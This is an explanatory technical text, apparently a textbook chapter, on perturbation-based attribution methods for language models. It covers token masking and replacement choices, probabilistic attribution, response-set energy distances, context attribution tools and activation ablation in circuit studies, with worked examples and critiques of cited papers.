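A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts a probability for every possible next token. To find out which parts of a prompt a response depended on, we can again keep some tokens, replace the others and rerun the model.

Removing part of an input is harder with text than with images. A pixel can fade gradually to grey, but no word lies halfway between "not" and "very", and no token means "nothing here". Deleting a token shifts every later token one position earlier.

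Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce many responses. To measure the effect of resampling part of the prompt, we can fix one response and measure how much its probability falls, or draw many responses to each prompt and compare them. The first option is simpler, but it treats "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as different outputs. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives this example and uses the second option.

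### Filling one gap in a sentence

Suppose a prompt asks whether the review "The film was not good" is positive or negative, and we hide the word "not":

| Filling | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| deletion | The film was good |
| blocked attention | The film was … good, with the gap still counted as a position |
| padding or mask token | The film was (special token) good |
| random token | The film was carburettor good |
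| synonym from another model | The film was never good |
| neutral word from another model | The film was also good |
| draws given the context | The film was very good; The film was so good; The film was not good |

Deleting "not" should change the answer to "positive", so the word looks decisive. Replacing it with the synonym should leave the answer "negative", so the word looks unimportant. Both results are correct, but deletion tests the effect of losing the word, while replacement tests the effect of rewording it.

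Deletion happens to work well in this example, but hiding "film" instead would leave "The was not good". *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) argues that such gaps often break the grammar and make the output erratic. One version of its method therefore uses GPT-4o mini to fill them with neutral words that fit the sentence.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps the hidden token in place but stops every other position from attending to it, much like leaving patches out of a vision transformer's input. The block must apply both when the model processes the prompt and when it generates the response, because otherwise later prompt tokens would already carry information about the hidden one.

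Replacing tokens with random ones produces very strange text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure the probability of 300 Wikipedia passages before and after altering them. The typical probability per token was about 1 in 50 for the original passages. It fell to about 1 in 230 when they replaced 30% of the words with synonyms from a dictionary database, and to 1 in 5,300 when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones.

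Drawing replacement tokens based on the context is closest to conditional replacement, but an ordinary language model can't fill a gap directly, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. For the gap in "The film was ___ good", it might produce "directed", which doesn't fit before "good". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning a model to take a sentence with gaps and output a complete version. The model also receives a label, such as "positive", which can influence the words it generates.

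### Is a mask token neutral?

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces hidden words with a "[MASK]" token. It states that this removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim about GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models.

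The claim would be reasonable for BERT, which was trained largely to guess masked words. But the 50 models that Qin and colleagues tested generate text from left to right, and most such models never see a mask token in training. Their appendix shows that the "mask" is the token for unknown text in Llama 2, a reserved token in Llama 3, and the end-of-text marker in most of the Qwen models.

None of these clearly represents "no information". Llama 2 can spell out unfamiliar characters byte by byte, so its unknown token should almost never occur in training. An end-of-text marker does occur, but it usually separates unrelated documents. In "The film was (end of text) good", it suggests that "good" starts a new document.

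The choice could affect their results. Qin and colleagues measure how words interact by comparing masked versions of a prompt. For the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the log-odds of the correct answer when only the named words are kept. The special token also replaces the other words being studied, such as "He" and "is" in "He is a green hand", so all four terms come from prompts that contain it. In the examples they show, small formatting changes such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made 60% to 80% of the strong interactions unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Unstable means that the interaction changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Some of this may reflect unstable reactions to the special token.

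They also prove that the interactions add up to the model's output on every masked prompt. This holds for any filling, even random words, so it isn't evidence that the mask is neutral. A better check would compare how often the model gives each answer on intact and masked prompts, as the measure of missingness bias does.

The choice of special token doesn't always matter. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests a family of gradient-based attribution methods. It first hid tokens by setting their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) to zero, then repeated the test with padding tokens. One of its methods still came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This supports the comparison between methods, though the scores of individual tokens could have changed.

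### Using the model's own probabilities

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid special tokens by averaging over every token that could have stood in the gap. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ a fixed response and $p_{-i}$ the prompt with the token at position $i$ unknown. The score of that token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-i})}.$$

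The numerator takes one run of the model. For the denominator, we put each token $t$ in the gap and average the probability of the response:

$$P(r \mid p_{-i}) = \sum_t B(t)\, P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } i).$$

The weight $B(t)$ is the probability of $t$ given the tokens on both sides of the gap. The model provides only probabilities given earlier tokens, but Bayes' rule turns these into the weights we need:

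$$B(t) = \frac{P(t \mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, t)}{\sum_u P(u \mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, u)}.$$

The first factor is how likely $t$ is after the earlier tokens, and the second is how likely the rest of the prompt is after $t$. Suppose only three words can follow "The film was":

| Candidate | Probability after "The film was" | Probability that the rest follows | Product | Weight $B$ |
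|---|---|---|---|---|
| directed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.8 |

If the model answers "negative" with probability 0.95 after "not" and 0.05 after "very", the denominator is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.23$. The score of "not" is $\log(0.95/0.23)$, or about 1.42. A negative score would mean that the plausible alternatives make the response more likely, on average, than the original token does.

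This is conditional replacement of one component at a time, with the language model as its own inpainter, so it needs no second model and has no sampling error. As usual with conditional replacement, predictable tokens get low scores. The original token is one of the candidates in the sum, so the denominator is at least $B(p_i)\,P(r \mid p)$, and the score can't exceed $-\log B(p_i)$. If the context makes a token 99% certain, its score is at most about 0.01, however much the response depends on it.

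This limit may explain why, in the paper, single-token headings such as "Question" got high scores but "Passage", which the models split into two tokens, scored lower. One token of a word is easier to guess when the other is visible.

In newer models, tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to predict from their context, while in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo they were often hard to predict. Shilpika and colleagues read this as a sign that the older models had learned the distribution of text less well. That may be right, but part of the pattern in the newer models follows from the scoring formula, which can't give a very predictable token a high positive score.

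The scores did help repair one prompt. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled response to a question headed "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The model's calculations favoured "entence" in its place. Changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a more coherent response, and so did the nonsense word "Passentence".

In a broader check, Shilpika and colleagues replaced each token with its most probable alternatives and generated new responses. Replacing tokens with scores far from zero produced more varied responses. On four standard tests of faithfulness, the method usually did better than five others or came close. But the evidence covers only seven prompts and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

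The score rests on assumptions, although Shilpika and colleagues call it parameter-free. The model's probabilities have to describe the prompt well, which is less certain for chat models because developers often fine-tune them only on the responses. Hiding one token at a time also misses evidence that appears twice. Computing the score requires the model's full probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide.

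The method also takes a lot of computation. Every candidate token at each position needs its own run, so a 20-token prompt takes about a million runs with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using only the most probable candidates. If we chose them from the preceding words alone, we could leave out a candidate with a large weight. In the table, "very" would rank last, although it ends up with 80% of the weight.

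### Comparing sets of responses

Rauba and colleagues' method needs only the ability to send prompts and read responses. It works as follows:

1. Draw 40 responses to the original prompt.
2. Ask GPT-4 for synonyms of one word. For "accused" it gave "alleged", "charged" and "indicted".
3. Put one synonym in the prompt and draw 40 new responses.
4. Convert every response to an embedding, so that responses with similar meanings are close together.
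5. Compute the energy distance between the two sets, and average it over the synonyms.

For embeddings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the original responses and $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$ of the new ones, the energy distance is

$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} d(y'_a, y'_b).$$

It is large if responses from different sets are further apart than responses from the same set. The paper's main text uses a similarity for $d$, which would reverse the sign, but the code uses cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

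Cosine distance makes the score simpler than it looks. If we scale every embedding to length 1, the formula reduces exactly to

$$E = \lVert \bar y - \bar y' \rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the two average embeddings. Rauba and colleagues wanted a measure that also captures other changes in the distribution, but this one can't. Suppose the original embeddings point east and west equally often, and the new ones north and south. Both averages are zero, so the score is zero although the two sets have no response in common. Ordinary Euclidean distance would detect the difference.

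Even a word with no effect gets a positive score, because two samples never have exactly the same average. If two responses to the same prompt are typically 0.1 apart, such a word scores 0.005 on average with 40 responses per set. Rauba and colleagues therefore pool the two sets and randomly split them again 500 times, computing a score for each split. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one.

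They then average the p-values over the synonyms, which can hide a real effect. If one synonym has a p-value of 0.002 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33. In their medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they concluded that the model was stable. That conclusion is too strong, because they averaged the p-values and used synonyms that barely change the meaning.

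They also compared how seven models ranked the words of the medical prompt. The rank correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models may depend on different words, but noise could also produce low correlations. Running the same model twice would help separate these explanations.

The method is most useful for finding words that shouldn't matter. Rauba and colleagues give the example of legal advice that changes with a person's name. It is less useful for finding the words that a response depends on, since swapping "not" for "never" would give "not" a low score. It also requires many new responses, such as 6,000 for a 50-word prompt with three synonyms per word.

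### Hiding whole sentences and documents

In a long prompt, the natural components are sentences or documents. Deleting these is less of a problem because the remaining sentences are still ordinary text, though a sentence like "It was withdrawn the next day" makes little sense without the one before it.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each source in turn and measures how much the probability of the response falls. With 1,000 sentences, this takes 1,000 runs plus one for the full text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes AttriBoT as reducing this computation by reusing earlier results, testing the text hierarchically and using proxy models. Suppose the 1,000 sentences form 100 paragraphs of ten. If we delete each paragraph in turn, then each sentence in the five most important paragraphs, we need 150 deletions. We could still miss an important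 sentence if another paragraph repeats it.

ContextCite instead deletes random groups of sources and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights, much as LIME does. In one dataset in *Tokengeist* (2026), a typical conversation has 77 sentences, but the test uses only 64 random deletions. There are more unknown weights than measurements, so many sets of weights fit equally well, and the penalty on their size determines the result.

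*Tokengeist* applies such a method repeatedly, first to find the sentences that influenced a response, then to find the earlier sentences that influenced those. With ContextCite and Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of correct original sources it found from 41.6% to 85.7%. The gain makes sense for conversations in which an early fact reaches the final answer through several intermediate messages. But repeating the method takes more runs, because each sentence it traces becomes a new response to explain.

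*TracLLM* (2025) searches long contexts for the texts responsible for an output, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. It was developed because Shapley methods need too much computation or are too inaccurate at this length. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* studies how few runs are enough to approximate every leave-one-out effect at once, and gives a guarantee that assumes the model is stable.

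A source can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, deleting the document will hardly change the model's answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore compares some methods' scores with a run that has no context. This run shows how much of the response the model can produce from training alone.

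The same approach works for other large groups of components. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that read both images and text. They replace the whole image, the whole text or both with padding embeddings, then use Shapley values to divide the credit between the two. This takes only three extra runs, but ranking individual words and image patches requires a separate method.

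### Replacing activations inside the network

We can also treat a network's internal parts as the components, such as its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head's output is called an activation. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of heads that is enough for a particular task. To test a circuit, they make it the kept subset and replace all activations outside it.

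*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual ways to replace a model's activations. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, so both use fixed baselines. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, which makes it a form of random replacement.

Suppose an attention head outputs 4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones. Replacing its output with zero gives the later layers a value far from any they normally receive. The mean, 5, is closer, but no input produces it. Resampling always gives 4 or 6, though a 6 may conflict with the outputs of other heads that still encode a singular subject. Matching activations position by position also requires the two inputs to have the same number of tokens, so Chan and colleagues used this kind of intervention only for changes that preserve the token count.

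Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results because the mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The correlation between the two methods' accuracy drops was at least 0.988 for five models but only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

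*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided the inputs for a task into bands and tested whether a circuit found on one band worked better on that band than on the others. The result depended on the type of ablation. With resample ablation, the circuit did work better on its own band, by a small but statistically significant margin in every model ($p \le 0.028$). With mean ablation, the advantage wasn't significant in any model, and with zero ablation it almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and that the circuits weren't specialised.

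The zero-ablation result is weak evidence for this, because the larger models' accuracy fell to 2% or less, too low for one circuit to do much better than another. Under mean ablation, the circuits still reached accuracies of 14% to 68% on their own bands. But the part shared by all the circuits had almost no accuracy in the larger models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the specialisation, but it doesn't rule it out.

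The choice of inputs that supply the replacements can also change the result. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up labels from examples in a prompt, first took replacement activations from prompts that could use a different pair of labels. When it took them only from prompts with the same labels, one result reversed. For a Qwen model, the circuit's score on prompts with symbols as labels fell from +0.49 to −0.28.
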